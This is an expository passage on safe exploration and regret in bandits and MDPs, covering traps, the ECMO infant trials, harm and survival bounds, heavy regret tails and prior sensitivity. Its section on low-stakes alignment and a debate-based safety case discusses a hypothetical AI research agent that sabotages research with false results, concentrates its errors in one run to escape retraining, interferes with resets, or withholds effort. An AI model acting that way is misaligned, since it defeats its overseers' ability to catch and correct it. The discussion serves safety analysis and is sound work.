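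An agent that always maximizes expected reward can stop exploring altogether. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action pays 0.5, and a second action pays nothing until some unknown time, after which it pays 1. Under the prior, the second action has a one-half probability of never paying and a one-quarter probability of paying from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the beginning is worthwhile, because the expected value of that plan is 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

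The theorem does not apply to such an agent because it is not asymptotically optimal. If the second action starts to yield reward at step 200, the agent will never learn this. Leike's thesis reports a general result of this kind by Laurent Orseau, who called it the "good enough effect". The class of all computable environments always contains one in which an agent that maximizes expected reward ends up permanently 0.5 below the optimal value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

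Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring at that point. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out. But how cautious such an agent is depends entirely on its prior, and Leike's thesis shows that a bad prior can lock it into almost any policy that earns some reward. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality and aims only to do at least as well as a mentor, who does the exploring.

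## From a count of mistakes to an amount of harm

In the traps described so far, a single mistake ruins the agent's own future. But many irreversible mistakes harm someone else and leave the agent able to continue. If a patient dies because a doctor gave them the worse of two treatments, the doctor can still treat the next patient, whose chances are the same as before.

Such a trial is a bandit problem, so the agent returns to its starting state after every patient and the recurrence assumption holds. A limit on the expected number of inferior treatments therefore also limits the expected deaths they cause, so regret is a reasonable measure of safety.

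### Deaths in the ECMO trials

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine to add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tested it on newborns with severe lung failure. They estimated that the infants had at least an 80% chance of dying under conventional treatment, and did not want to withhold ECMO from half of them.

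They used a method called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, the statisticians draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add one for the other treatment.

The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball in the urn. The next eight infants all drew ECMO and survived, and randomization stopped under a rule fixed in advance. Two more infants then received ECMO and survived, bringing the totals to 11 survivors on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment. Starting from three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, the chance of drawing ECMO eight times in a row is 27% if every ECMO patient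 survives, so such a lopsided trial was not a rare outcome.

When planning the trial, Bartlett and colleagues expected survival rates of about 90% with ECMO and 10% without. At these rates, each infant on conventional treatment adds 0.8 expected deaths. For 1,000 infants, the choice of method would matter a great deal:

| Method | Infants on conventional treatment | Expected excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
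| Equal randomization throughout | 500 | 400 |
| The urn, without a stopping rule | 105 | 84 |
| A rule that matches the Lai–Robbins bound | about 4 | about 3 |

The urn keeps assigning about a tenth of the infants to conventional treatment, because every death on ECMO adds a conventional ball. Its excess deaths therefore grow in proportion to the number of patients. Among a million infants there would be about 80,000 excess deaths, compared with about six under a rule with logarithmic regret, such as Thompson sampling.

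The trial did not settle the medical question. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, objected that the trial gave very little information about conventional treatment, because only one infant had received it and that infant was the most severely ill in the study. Ware and his medical colleagues ran a second trial at two Harvard hospitals. They randomized infants equally between the two treatments until four infants had died on one of them, then gave every later infant the other. Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and one died.

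Berry (1989) argued in *Ethics and ECMO* that the earlier evidence had been sufficient and that the second trial should never have taken place. At the overall ECMO death rate of one in 29, about 0.3 deaths would have been expected among the ten infants given conventional treatment, instead of the four that occurred. Berry also objected that the parents of these infants did not learn that ECMO was an option. He wrote that "ethical concerns win" when they conflict with scientific aims.

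Regret adds up deaths across patients, so an extra death now lowers regret if the information it provides prevents two later. Berry rejected that trade-off. He wanted parents to choose with all the available evidence, and researchers to learn about conventional treatment from the records of earlier patients. But those records can mislead: at the Harvard hospitals, 11 of 13 comparable infants had died in the two years examined before the trial, a much higher rate than the four in ten during it. A method that quickly abandons a treatment collects little evidence about how bad that treatment is.

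Ware's design directly limited the number of deaths, whichever treatment was better. Its weakness, Berry noted, was that it could stop on almost no evidence. If four of six infants had died on conventional treatment and three of four on ECMO, the trial would have dropped conventional treatment even though its survival rate was higher. According to *The Story of ECMO*, a later retrospective, the 1985 trial was the critical one, and ECMO became standard practice for newborns between 1980 and 2000.

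### The expected harm under a logarithmic bound

The same reasoning applies to any agent whose mistakes harm others without changing what the agent can do next. Let h be the largest expected harm from a single wrong action, including any that appears later, and let h₀ be the largest expected harm from a single action of the optimal policy. If the logarithmic bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, then

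expected harm up to time T ≤ h(B + C log T) + h₀T + δhT.

The first term covers mistakes in runs where the bound holds. The second is the harm that even the optimal policy would cause. The third covers runs where the bound fails, in which every action might be wrong.

Suppose B is 200, C is 50 and the agent runs for a million steps. The bound then allows about 891 wrong actions. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, the first term comes to about 0.9 injuries. This is useful, because an agent that never learned and always took the wrong action would cause about 1,000.

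The third term can be much larger than the first. If the guarantee leaves out 5% of runs, it adds 50 injuries. The designer can choose a smaller δ, but in Gopalan and Mannor's proof B grows in proportion to 1/δ. If B is 200 at 5%, the limits are:

| Share of runs left out (δ) | B | Limit on injuries when the bound holds | Added for the other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0.9 | 50 | 51 |
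| 0.3% | 3,333 | 4.0 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 100.7 | 0.1 | 101 |

No choice of δ brings the total much below seven. Longer runs need a smaller δ, and even with the best δ for each run length, the bound on expected harm grows with √T instead of log T. The agent may well do better, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee it. Bandit results that directly bound the expected number of wrong actions avoid this problem, because an expectation already includes the bad runs.

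The value of h must come from outside the theorem. Since the bound does not specify which wrong actions the agent will take, h must cover the most harmful one available. If most mistakes delay a parcel but one could kill a pedestrian, the safe assumption is that any of the 891 could be fatal. Regret bounds normally assume that rewards lie within a fixed range, so h is finite when the reward counts the harm. Liaw and Plaut drop this assumption and let a single action do unlimited harm. Their agent may abstain, and a cautious algorithm's regret still grows more slowly than T if the situations the agent faces come from a fixed distribution.

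### Harm that the optimal policy also does

Regret compares the agent with the optimal policy, so it leaves out any harm that both would do. An agent that gave ECMO to every infant from the start would have no regret, although some infants would still die. If the optimal policy injures someone once in 100,000 steps, it causes about ten injuries in a million steps, far more than the 0.9 from learning.

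The problem is worse when the reward function omits the harm. In Gopalan and Mannor's theorem, "optimal" means optimal for the reward function the agent is given. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward for fast deliveries and receives no penalty for collisions. The shortcut through the car park is then the optimal route, and a robot that always takes it has zero regret and about 1,000 collisions in a million trips. Better learning leads to more harm in this case, because a robot that ignored its experience and chose between the two routes by tossing a coin would have about 500 collisions on the shortcut.

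The ECMO trial had a mild version of this problem. Updating the urn required a quick result, so the trial counted an infant as a success once the lungs had recovered and the infant had been off the ventilator for 24 hours. Three of the 11 infants counted as survivors later died. Two had congenital conditions that doctors had not diagnosed before treatment. The third had a brain haemorrhage while on ECMO, which caused severe neurological damage, and died at 18 months. At least four other children showed developmental delay or mild neurological problems, which Bartlett and colleagues could not attribute with confidence to either the illness or the treatment. The trial had already added a ball to the urn for each success, and these later outcomes did not change that.

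Deaths on conventional treatment were so common that these later harms probably did not change which treatment was better. But if two treatments had similar short-term survival, a trial could settle on the one that causes more long-term damage, and its measured regret would still be low.

### A harm that ends the process

Now suppose that the agent's mistakes can destroy the agent itself or shut down the whole operation. If it takes C log T wrong actions and survives each with probability 1 − p, its chance of surviving them all is

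(1 − p)^(C log T) ≈ T^(−pC).

With C = 50 and p = 0.001, the exponent is −0.05, and the chance of surviving a million steps is about one half. The earlier example in which survival fell as 1/T is the case where pC equals 1. Small changes in p have large effects:

| Chance that a wrong action is fatal | Survival to 1 million steps | Survival to 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 93% | 90% |
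| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.003% |

Adding the constant B = 200 lowers the middle figure for a million steps from 50% to 41%. These calculations assume that an agent's number of wrong actions grows logarithmically for as long as it survives. Theorem 1 does not prove this, because an agent that can destroy itself violates the recurrence assumption.

In the injury example, the logarithmic term led to about 0.7 injuries. Here the agent takes the same number of wrong actions, each with the same risk, but after a fatal mistake it loses all the reward it would have gone on to earn. Averaged over runs, it loses about 47% of the reward available in a million steps, so its regret is close to linear.

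The probability of survival can stay above a fixed level only if the total number of risky mistakes stops growing. An agent that takes at most 200 wrong actions, however long it runs, has an 82% chance of surviving them all. But the earlier lower bounds imply that any agent that learns well in every environment must keep making mistakes wherever confusing models exist.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore gives the agent a different objective, which is to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. This chance is the product of the payoffs from every step, where each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step. Regret is the difference between a mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run and the agent's, and it must approach zero as the run gets longer.

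The usual goal in online learning, that the average regret per step approaches zero, is far weaker. An average risk of 1/√T per step over T steps meets it, but when T is a million, that is one in 1,000 per step, which makes catastrophe practically certain. In their 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues apply the stricter goal to sums as well as products, and interpret the sum as the total irreversible damage, which suits harms to separate victims. In both versions, the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for the planned length of the run, because an agent that will act a million times must take less risk per step than one that will act a thousand times.

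### When too many losses end the trial

Some processes have to stop when individual harms add up to too much. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a bandit that starts with a budget, to which every reward or loss is added. The process ends when the budget runs out. In a medical trial, an ethics committee might set the budget so that the trial stops if too many patients do badly. Stopping protects later patients from a poor treatment but also ends the search for a better one.

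Riou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in this setting. A small example shows why. Suppose one treatment succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. The budget starts at 1, each success adds 1 and each failure subtracts 1, so a failure with the first patient ends the trial. A doctor who knows the better treatment gets past the first patient with probability 0.6, while a learner with no information must guess and gets past with probability 0.5. After a success the budget is 2, and even perfect choices from then on give only a five in nine chance of never running out.

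The informed doctor therefore has a 33% chance of continuing indefinitely, and the learner has at most a 28% chance. Each surviving trial gains about 0.2 units per patient, so the difference amounts to a loss of about 11,000 units over a million patients, and the loss grows in proportion to T. It comes from the first choice, which the learner makes before it has any data.

Riou and colleagues instead look for policies that cannot be improved on one problem without getting worse on another. Such a policy has to favour treatments that look good in the first few patients, because an ordinary period of exploration could exhaust the budget. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds a parameter that weighs reward against the risk of ruin, but someone still has to choose its value.

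### Low-stakes alignment

A designer could instead look for deployments in which a few mistakes can't do much damage. *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Retraining then corrects the system before its bad decisions cause irreversible harm.

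The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the expected total value, assuming that an aligned system (one that acts as people intend) makes every later decision. The second, k, is the delay in steps between a decision and the retraining that takes it into account. The goal is for the total value to fall short of what an aligned system would have achieved by at most the order of

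ρk√T.

If a decision can lose at most 1 unit and retraining takes 10 steps, the bound is about 10,000 units over a million steps, ignoring constants. That is 1% of the total if each step is worth 1 unit. But if one decision could lose all million units, the bound would be 10,000 times larger than the total, so it would guarantee nothing.

This bound counts past mistakes in full, including a crash on step 1,501. The loss from each decision includes all its future consequences, and these losses add up exactly to the difference between this system and an aligned system that had made every decision from the beginning.

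The low-stakes condition limits the size of a loss, whereas Gopalan and Mannor's recurrence assumption requires the agent to get back to where it was. The waiting state that takes a million steps to leave satisfies recurrence but is not low-stakes, because a single decision there loses about a million units. A move that the agent can never undo violates recurrence, but it is still low-stakes if it loses almost nothing.

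Even in a low-stakes setting, Christiano's argument has two gaps. First, gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, has a proven regret bound of this kind only for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects a similar result to hold in practice, partly because any failure to find the best model would also affect the aligned system used for comparison. Second, the argument requires a perfect training objective. If the objective leaves out some harm, retraining reinforces harmful decisions along with useful ones.

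Christiano considers the second gap dangerous even when every decision is minor. In a world with strong safeguards, where any big change takes thousands of small steps, an AI system could still cause great damage "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people did not understand the steps. No single decision would violate the low-stakes condition or prompt anyone to correct the objective.

### A safety case that depends on low stakes

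*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in the most detail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

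During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a simulated human judge decides which one earns the reward. The aim is to make honesty the winning strategy. The company continues the debates during deployment, evaluates every action and retrains the agent every k steps. If the method works, the agent errs in at most a small fraction ε of its actions.

To get from errors to harm, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent may be trying to cause as much damage as it can through whatever the debates fail to catch. They argue that successful sabotage would still take at least Z bad actions, more than the agent can take in one run. If a run has 1,000 actions and ε is 1%, the expected number of errors is ten. That might be safe if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but would not be if it takes five.

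Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. Among other things, it lacks evidence that the debaters have not deliberately avoided high-reward strategies, and nobody yet knows how to obtain that evidence reliably. Avoiding those strategies would keep training from reinforcing them.

Errors in the reward signal also change the bound. If the signal is wrong in a share ε′ of cases, the possible loss grows to the order of

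ρk√T + ρε′T.

With the earlier figures and ε′ = 1%, each term is 10,000 units after a million steps. After a billion steps, the second term is about 30 times the first. More training data does not remove the second term, because the agent learns from a signal that is wrong at a constant rate.

The resets are meant to make each run a fresh case, like the next patient in a trial, but they clear only the datacentre. By then the research paper has left the datacentre, and a misleading result in it could influence the company's later work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that subtly misleading statements could add up over many papers, and that a system might interfere with the reset.

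They also expect that the low-stakes condition will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a few errors could be catastrophic. They mainly hope that developers can use earlier systems, under careful conditions, to do the research needed to make later ones safe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify hazards and reduce the harm they could cause, whereas alignment safety cases have tended to justify a finished system at deployment. This criticism matters most to the debate proposal in setting the value of Z, which depends on a thorough analysis of how sabotage could happen. Buhl and colleagues note that online training could make the agent more capable, so that sabotage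 takes fewer bad actions than at the start.

How errors are distributed across runs also matters. If errors were independent, a run of 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate would practically never contain 50 of them. But if the error rate is only known to average 1% across many runs, one run in five could contain 50 errors and the rest none. An agent trying to sabotage research would have reason to concentrate its errors this way, and retraining could stop it only if the debates caught enough of the errors before the run ended.

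## Rare runs with very large regret

Chance alone can also concentrate errors in a few runs. If 99,999 agents out of 100,000 make ten mistakes each in a million steps, and the remaining agent gets stuck on the wrong action and makes a million, the average is still only about 20 mistakes per agent.

The regret tail is the chance that a single run has regret far above the average. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn show that the bandit algorithms with the lowest average regret have heavy tails. For many kinds of reward, every algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound, including Thompson sampling, satisfies

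P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between any small power of T and a fixed share of T. In a million steps, about one run in 10,000 will have regret above 10,000, and one in 100,000 will have regret above 100,000. The rule gives the power of x but leaves out slower-growing factors, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

Average regret can still grow logarithmically with such a tail. If the rule held exactly for regrets from 1 to a million, the average regret would be 14.8, and the worst 0.01% of runs would contribute 5.6 of that.

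### How a hospital can abandon the better treatment

Suppose a hospital knows that its standard treatment works for 50% of patients. A new treatment works for 60%, but the hospital doesn't know whether its success rate is 60% or 40%. Thompson sampling starts by giving these two possibilities equal probability. Whenever it samples 40%, the patient gets the standard treatment, which provides no evidence about the new one.

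Each failure of the new treatment multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 1.5, and each success divides them by 1.5. When failures outnumber successes by 17, the odds are 985 to 1, and the chance of this ever happening is one in 985. If it does happen, Thompson sampling gives the standard treatment to another 985 patients on average before it tries the new one again. When failures outnumber successes by 34, the odds are about 970,000 to 1, the chance of this ever happening is about one in 970,000, and the average delay is about 970,000 patients.

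In any single run, the hospital eventually recognizes the better treatment and stops making mistakes. But the average number of mistakes across runs keeps growing with log T, because delays ten times as long are ten times as rare, so they add as much to the average as shorter ones.

### Where the 1/x comes from

Fan and Glynn prove the general result by considering how likely the best option's rewards are to look like draws from a distribution z whose average is below that of the second-best option.

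1. An algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound will then treat the best option as inferior and try it only about log T / KL(z ‖ second-best) times in T steps.
2. The chance that the best option produces n rewards that look like z is about exp(−n × KL(z ‖ best)).
3. Putting the number of trials from step 1 into step 2 gives a chance of about T^(−r), where r = KL(z ‖ best) / KL(z ‖ second-best).

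The most likely way to go wrong is the z with the smallest r. If r can be made arbitrarily close to 1, the chance that the agent spends most of its run on the wrong option is about 1/T. This chance cannot be much larger, because the average regret would then grow faster than log T.

The algorithm's efficiency makes it vulnerable. It tries an option that looks inferior only about log T times in T steps, so about log T unlucky rewards from the best option are enough to mislead it for T steps. The agent corrects the opposite error, overrating an inferior option, because it keeps trying that option and seeing its real rewards. To stay wrong for T steps, it would need about T lucky rewards, and the chance of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with very large regret, the agent's estimates of the inferior options it has been using are almost certainly accurate.

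With Gaussian (normally distributed) rewards, an agent gets stuck on the third-best option only if both better options give unusually low rewards. The chance that KL-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that also attains the Lai–Robbins bound, tries that option more than x times therefore falls as about 1/x².

Low average regret also doesn't guarantee that higher moments, such as the average squared regret, are low. Where the 1/x rule holds, the average of regret to the power p grows at least about as fast as T^(p−1) for any p above 1, so the average squared regret grows roughly in proportion to T. A designer who considers one large loss worse than many small losses with the same total would judge these algorithms very differently from one who looks only at the average.

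### What an ordinary run looks like

Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, describe the runs in which the agent identifies the best option correctly. For two options with Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and a gap of Δ between their averages, they prove a law of large numbers: in almost every run, regret divided by log T approaches 2/Δ. They also prove a central limit theorem, which states that for large T the number of wrong choices has approximately a normal distribution, with

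mean (2/Δ²) log T and standard deviation (2/Δ²) √(2 log T).

With a gap of 0.5 and a million steps, ordinary runs average about 111 wrong choices, with a standard deviation of 42. Under this normal distribution, a run with 10,000 wrong choices would be more than 200 standard deviations above the mean and would never happen in practice, but under the 1/x rule it happens about once in 10,000 runs.

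The two results are consistent because the law of large numbers describes a single run as it gets longer, while the tail describes many runs of the same length. An agent that has abandoned the best option will return to it if the run lasts long enough, but at any given time a few agents have not yet returned.

Thompson sampling and a standard UCB algorithm (which chooses the option with the highest upper confidence bound) have the same two limits, but they differ in shorter runs. In a million simulated runs of 2,000 steps each, the number of wrong choices was more skewed under Thompson sampling, whose regret tended to be either very low or quite high. At 50,000 steps, the normal approximation for Thompson sampling was improving but still fairly poor.

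### Which rewards produce the heavy tail

The ratio r can get arbitrarily close to 1 if some possible rewards are so bad that they hardly help distinguish the best option from the second-best. Fan and Glynn call this property discrimination equivalence, and Gaussian rewards have it. If the two options average 0.6 and 0.5, and the best one starts with rewards around −10, then r is (10.6/10.5)², or about 1.02, and even worse rewards bring it closer to 1.

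Success-or-failure rewards do not have this property, because no outcome is worse than a failure. Suppose the hospital replaces its two candidate models with a uniform prior over all success rates for the new treatment. A long delay is then most likely to come from an unbroken series of failures. The chance of ten failures in a row is about one in 9,500. After them, the probability that the new treatment is better is one in 2,048, so the average delay is about 2,000 patients. The chance of a delay longer than x falls roughly as 1/x^1.32, which is faster than 1/x but still slow.

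The advantage shrinks as the two options become more alike. The power of x is 1.46 for success rates of 52.5% and 40%, and 1.26 for 47.5% and 40%. It approaches 1 as the gap closes. Fan and Glynn proved that these powers are exact for KL-UCB, but for Thompson sampling they proved only that the tail is at least this heavy. Their simulations of KL-UCB agreed with the predicted powers in runs of at most 10,000 steps.

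In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to classes of rewards that a single parameter cannot describe. They show that discrimination equivalence fails for two common classes, all rewards within a fixed range and all rewards with a fixed limit on a moment such as the average square. For example, if the best option always gives a reward of exactly 1, its early rewards can never be unusually low.

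For both classes, they prove that the tail of a generalized UCB algorithm is no heavier than about 1/x. It is not known in general how much lighter the tail is, but they determine the exact power when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values. A designer whose rewards are bounded may therefore face a lighter tail than the 1/x rule gives. The paper leaves the corresponding questions about Thompson sampling to future work.

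### When the agent underestimates the noise

Real rewards rarely match an algorithm's assumptions exactly. Fan and Glynn study the consequences mainly for KL-UCB. If the algorithm assumes Gaussian rewards with variance σ² but the actual variance is σ₀², the chance of regret above x falls as

x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

If the actual variance is twice the assumed variance, the chance of regret above x falls only as 1/√x. Regret above 10,000 then occurs in about one run in 100 instead of one in 10,000, and the average regret grows at least about as fast as √T. Fan and Glynn state that this result also holds for Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors.

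Their other findings on misspecification concern KL-UCB alone. The algorithm assumes that successive rewards from an option are independent, but in practice bad results may come in clusters. Suppose the best option succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%. With independent results, the power of x is 1.34. If the best option succeeds only 50% of the time after a failure and 87.5% after a success, its overall success rate is still 80%, but the power drops to 0.58.

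Such a mistake is hard to detect from ordinary runs. In the example with a gap of 0.5, doubling the actual variance leaves the typical number of wrong choices at 111 and raises the standard deviation from 42 to 59. This applies to both Thompson sampling and UCB. A designer who tested the agent in 20 runs would probably see nothing alarming, although the average regret no longer grows logarithmically.

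### Accepting more regret for a lighter tail

An agent can protect itself against a bad start by giving every option more trials. Fan and Glynn show that if a UCB algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the chance of regret above x falls at least as fast as about 1/x^(1+b). Doubling the exploration in the example raises the typical number of wrong choices from 111 to 221, but reduces the chance of regret above 10,000 from about one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. The average regret also stays logarithmic if the actual variance is up to twice the assumed variance.

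Any algorithm whose tail is this light in every environment of a class must have average regret at least 1 + b times the lowest possible. A designer can get a similar effect on the tail of Thompson sampling's regret by having the agent assume that rewards are noisier than they are, which slows the narrowing of its posterior.

An even lighter tail requires giving up logarithmic regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, proved that any algorithm with logarithmic average regret on every bandit has a tail that falls no faster than some power of T. With two options, their alternative tries both for roughly the first √T steps, whatever the results, and then commits to one more quickly than standard algorithms do. The chance that its regret is proportional to T falls like e^(−c√T), where c is a constant. On the hardest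 bandits, its average regret is on the order of √(T log T), which is close to the best possible. But on easy bandits it makes far more mistakes than Thompson sampling.

The designer can choose a point between these extremes. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023), Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu consider algorithms whose average regret on any fixed bandit is of order T^β. The lowest achievable chance of regret above x is then about e^(−T^β) if the agent knows T in advance and about e^(−x^β) if it does not. With β = 1/4 and a million steps, and ignoring constants, the chance of regret above 10,000 is about one in 50 trillion if the agent knows T and one in 22,000 if it does not. An agent deployed for an indefinite period does not know T, so it has much less protection against large regret for the same average regret.

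Risk-averse bandit algorithms address a different problem. In *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) judge each option by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Suppose one planting date always yields 5 tonnes of grain, while another yields 7 tonnes in nine years out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 6.3 tonnes, but its CVaR at 10% is zero, so a risk-averse farmer would choose the first.

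Their version of Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal for this criterion when rewards are bounded. It protects against options whose bad years are terrible by changing which option counts as best. It does not by itself prevent a rare run in which the agent stays with the wrong option for a long time after a misleading start.

### One agent and a fleet of 10,000

If δ is 5% in Gopalan and Mannor's Theorem 1, someone who owns one agent may face a 5% chance that its run exceeds the limit on wrong actions. The 5% is a probability over whole runs, not the share of days on which the agent misbehaves.

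A company that deploys 10,000 such agents in similar environments should expect up to 500 of them to break the limit. For a 95% chance that none does, it needs a δ of five in a million for each agent. But B grows in proportion to 1/δ, so it rises from the earlier figure of 200 at 5% to two million, which is useless as a limit for a run of a million steps. For the light-tailed algorithm of Simchi-Levi and colleagues, the regret bound depends on δ only through log(1/δ), which rises by a factor of about four for the same change in δ.

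The company also has to consider whether the agents fail independently. If they do, the 1/x rule gives a 63% chance that at least one of the 10,000 agents has regret above 10,000. If they share the same data and beliefs, one misleading start can affect the whole fleet. The expected number of failures may be the same in both cases, but a company that can repair 500 machines a year may not be able to cope with 10,000 failures at once.

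### From bandits to MDPs

These results on tails concern bandits, but the hospital example shows that they can also apply to MDPs. If the result of each treatment counts as a state, and the process then returns to the start for the next patient, the example is an MDP that meets all five of Gopalan and Mannor's assumptions. The chance of more than x wrong actions still falls only as about 1/x, so a better proof could not replace the 1/δ in B with a smaller power of 1/δ.

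Regret in other MDPs has lighter tails. A mistake can go uncorrected for a long time only if the agent's mistaken policy keeps it from seeing the evidence that would correct it. In the queue, the controller sees that evidence under every policy, so a misleading series of arrivals cannot keep its beliefs wrong for long.

Theorists have only begun to bound regret tails for MDPs in general. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives what it describes as the first tail bounds for standard optimistic algorithms in episodic MDPs with finitely many states. The bounds do not apply to Thompson sampling. They cover every level of regret above the average, and a tuning parameter trades average regret against the range over which the tail stays light.

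A bad run in an MDP can also be worse than anything in these bandit results. In a bandit, very large regret builds up over many steps, and the agent could switch to the better option at any of them. In an MDP, a single action can take away that choice, as normally happened in the earlier example of a state that takes a million steps to leave.

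## Priors near the true model and learning in live deployment

How long an agent stays wrong after a misleading start depends partly on how much probability its prior gave to the truth. Gopalan and Mannor's fifth assumption, the grain of truth, sets the minimum probability their theorem needs. This requirement is weak for an agent that runs forever, but a deployed agent runs for a limited time, and its designer may be wrong about what is possible.

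### What the grain of truth requires

Suppose the agent has completed k epochs, k_c of them under policy c, and that an epoch under that policy lasts τ_c steps on average. The expected evidence against a rival model θ is then the sum of k_c τ_c D_c(θ) over all policies. The first half of the assumption says that there are constants a₁ > 0 and a₂ ≥ 0 such that

prior{θ : Σ_c k_c τ_c D_c(θ) ≤ 1} ≥ a₁ k^(−a₂)

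for every way of dividing the k epochs among the policies. One unit of evidence changes the odds between two models by a factor of only 2.7, so the set in braces contains the models that the data could barely tell apart from the true one.

The second half sets a limit of the same form, with its own exponent a₄, for runs in which the agent followed the optimal policy in all but 3(log k)² epochs. In a million epochs, all other policies together would account for about 570. Only a₄ raises the information constant, by a factor of 1 + a₄.

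With a finite list of models, both exponents are zero, because the true model always belongs to the set and keeps its prior probability. With a smooth prior, a₄ is at most one half for each independent parameter, because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small error. In the busy queue, the true arrival rate is 0.6. If the controller can count arrivals directly, then after 10,000 steps the rates that are hard to rule out lie within about 0.007 of the truth, and a uniform prior gives them 1.4% of its probability. After a million steps, they lie within about 0.0007 and have 0.14%. A hundred times as much data reduces the probability to a tenth, which corresponds to an exponent of one half.

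Gopalan and Mannor's two-state example has four unknown switching probabilities. In it, a₂ is 2 but a₄ is only 1, because the optimal policy takes the same action in both states and nearly all the data concern two of the four probabilities. In a model with 15 independent parameters, a₄ could be as high as 7.5, and the agent would then need up to 8.5 log T of evidence against each confusing model.

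Many priors satisfy this assumption. In a finite list of models, a prior probability of one in a billion for the true model is enough, because the assumption sets no minimum for a₁, though such a small probability makes the constant B larger. A prior fails if it excludes a neighbourhood of the truth, such as all arrival rates between 0.55 and 0.65, or if its density near the truth drops towards zero faster than any power of the distance to it.

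### Two models that differ only on a rare event

The assumption measures distance by predicted transitions, so a model can be very close to the truth and badly wrong about a danger.

Suppose fast service breaks the queue's server once in 10,000 steps, and a candidate model puts the risk at one in 100,000. Each step of fast service yields 0.00014 units of evidence against that candidate. By the standard of the grain-of-truth assumption, this tenfold underestimate of the danger is about as small an error as putting the arrival rate at 0.608 instead of 0.6 in a model that has the breakdown risk right.

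The error in the arrival rate hardly matters, but the error in the breakdown risk reverses the optimal policy. Suppose a breakdown loses 2 million units, including the repair that puts the server back to work. At the true risk, each step of fast service loses an average of 200 units through breakdowns and is never worth it. At the risk in the candidate model, it loses an average of 20 units and is usually worth it.

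A prior can therefore satisfy the assumption even if most of its probability near the truth belongs to models that underestimate the danger. Theorem 1 still holds, but the agent learns the true risk from accidents, as the delivery robot does. In the 7,100 steps of fast service that yield one unit of evidence, the expected number of breakdowns is 0.7.

### How much a poor prior costs

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyzed how regret depends on the prior in the simplest case, a bandit with two actions and two candidate models. If the prior gives the true model a small probability p, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p). If p is close to 1, it is of order √((1 − p)T). They prove that both rates are the best possible for Thompson sampling. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by ten, and raising p from 99% to 99.99%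 divides it by ten.

When the prior is poor, the hardest problems are those in which only the better action distinguishes the true model from its rival. An agent that gives the true model a probability of 1% starts by trying that action about once every 100 steps, so it learns very slowly. When the prior is good, the hardest problems are those in which only the worse action distinguishes the two, which makes the rival a confusing model.

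Dividing Bayesian regret by the prior probability p, as in the earlier argument about unlikely environments, gives a worse dependence of 1/p. Liu and Li conjecture that the 1/√p dependence also holds for longer lists of models. They also note that continuous priors need some notion of nearness between models. Without one, observations about one model give no information about neighbouring models, and in the worst case Thompson sampling has linear regret under most of the possible true models.

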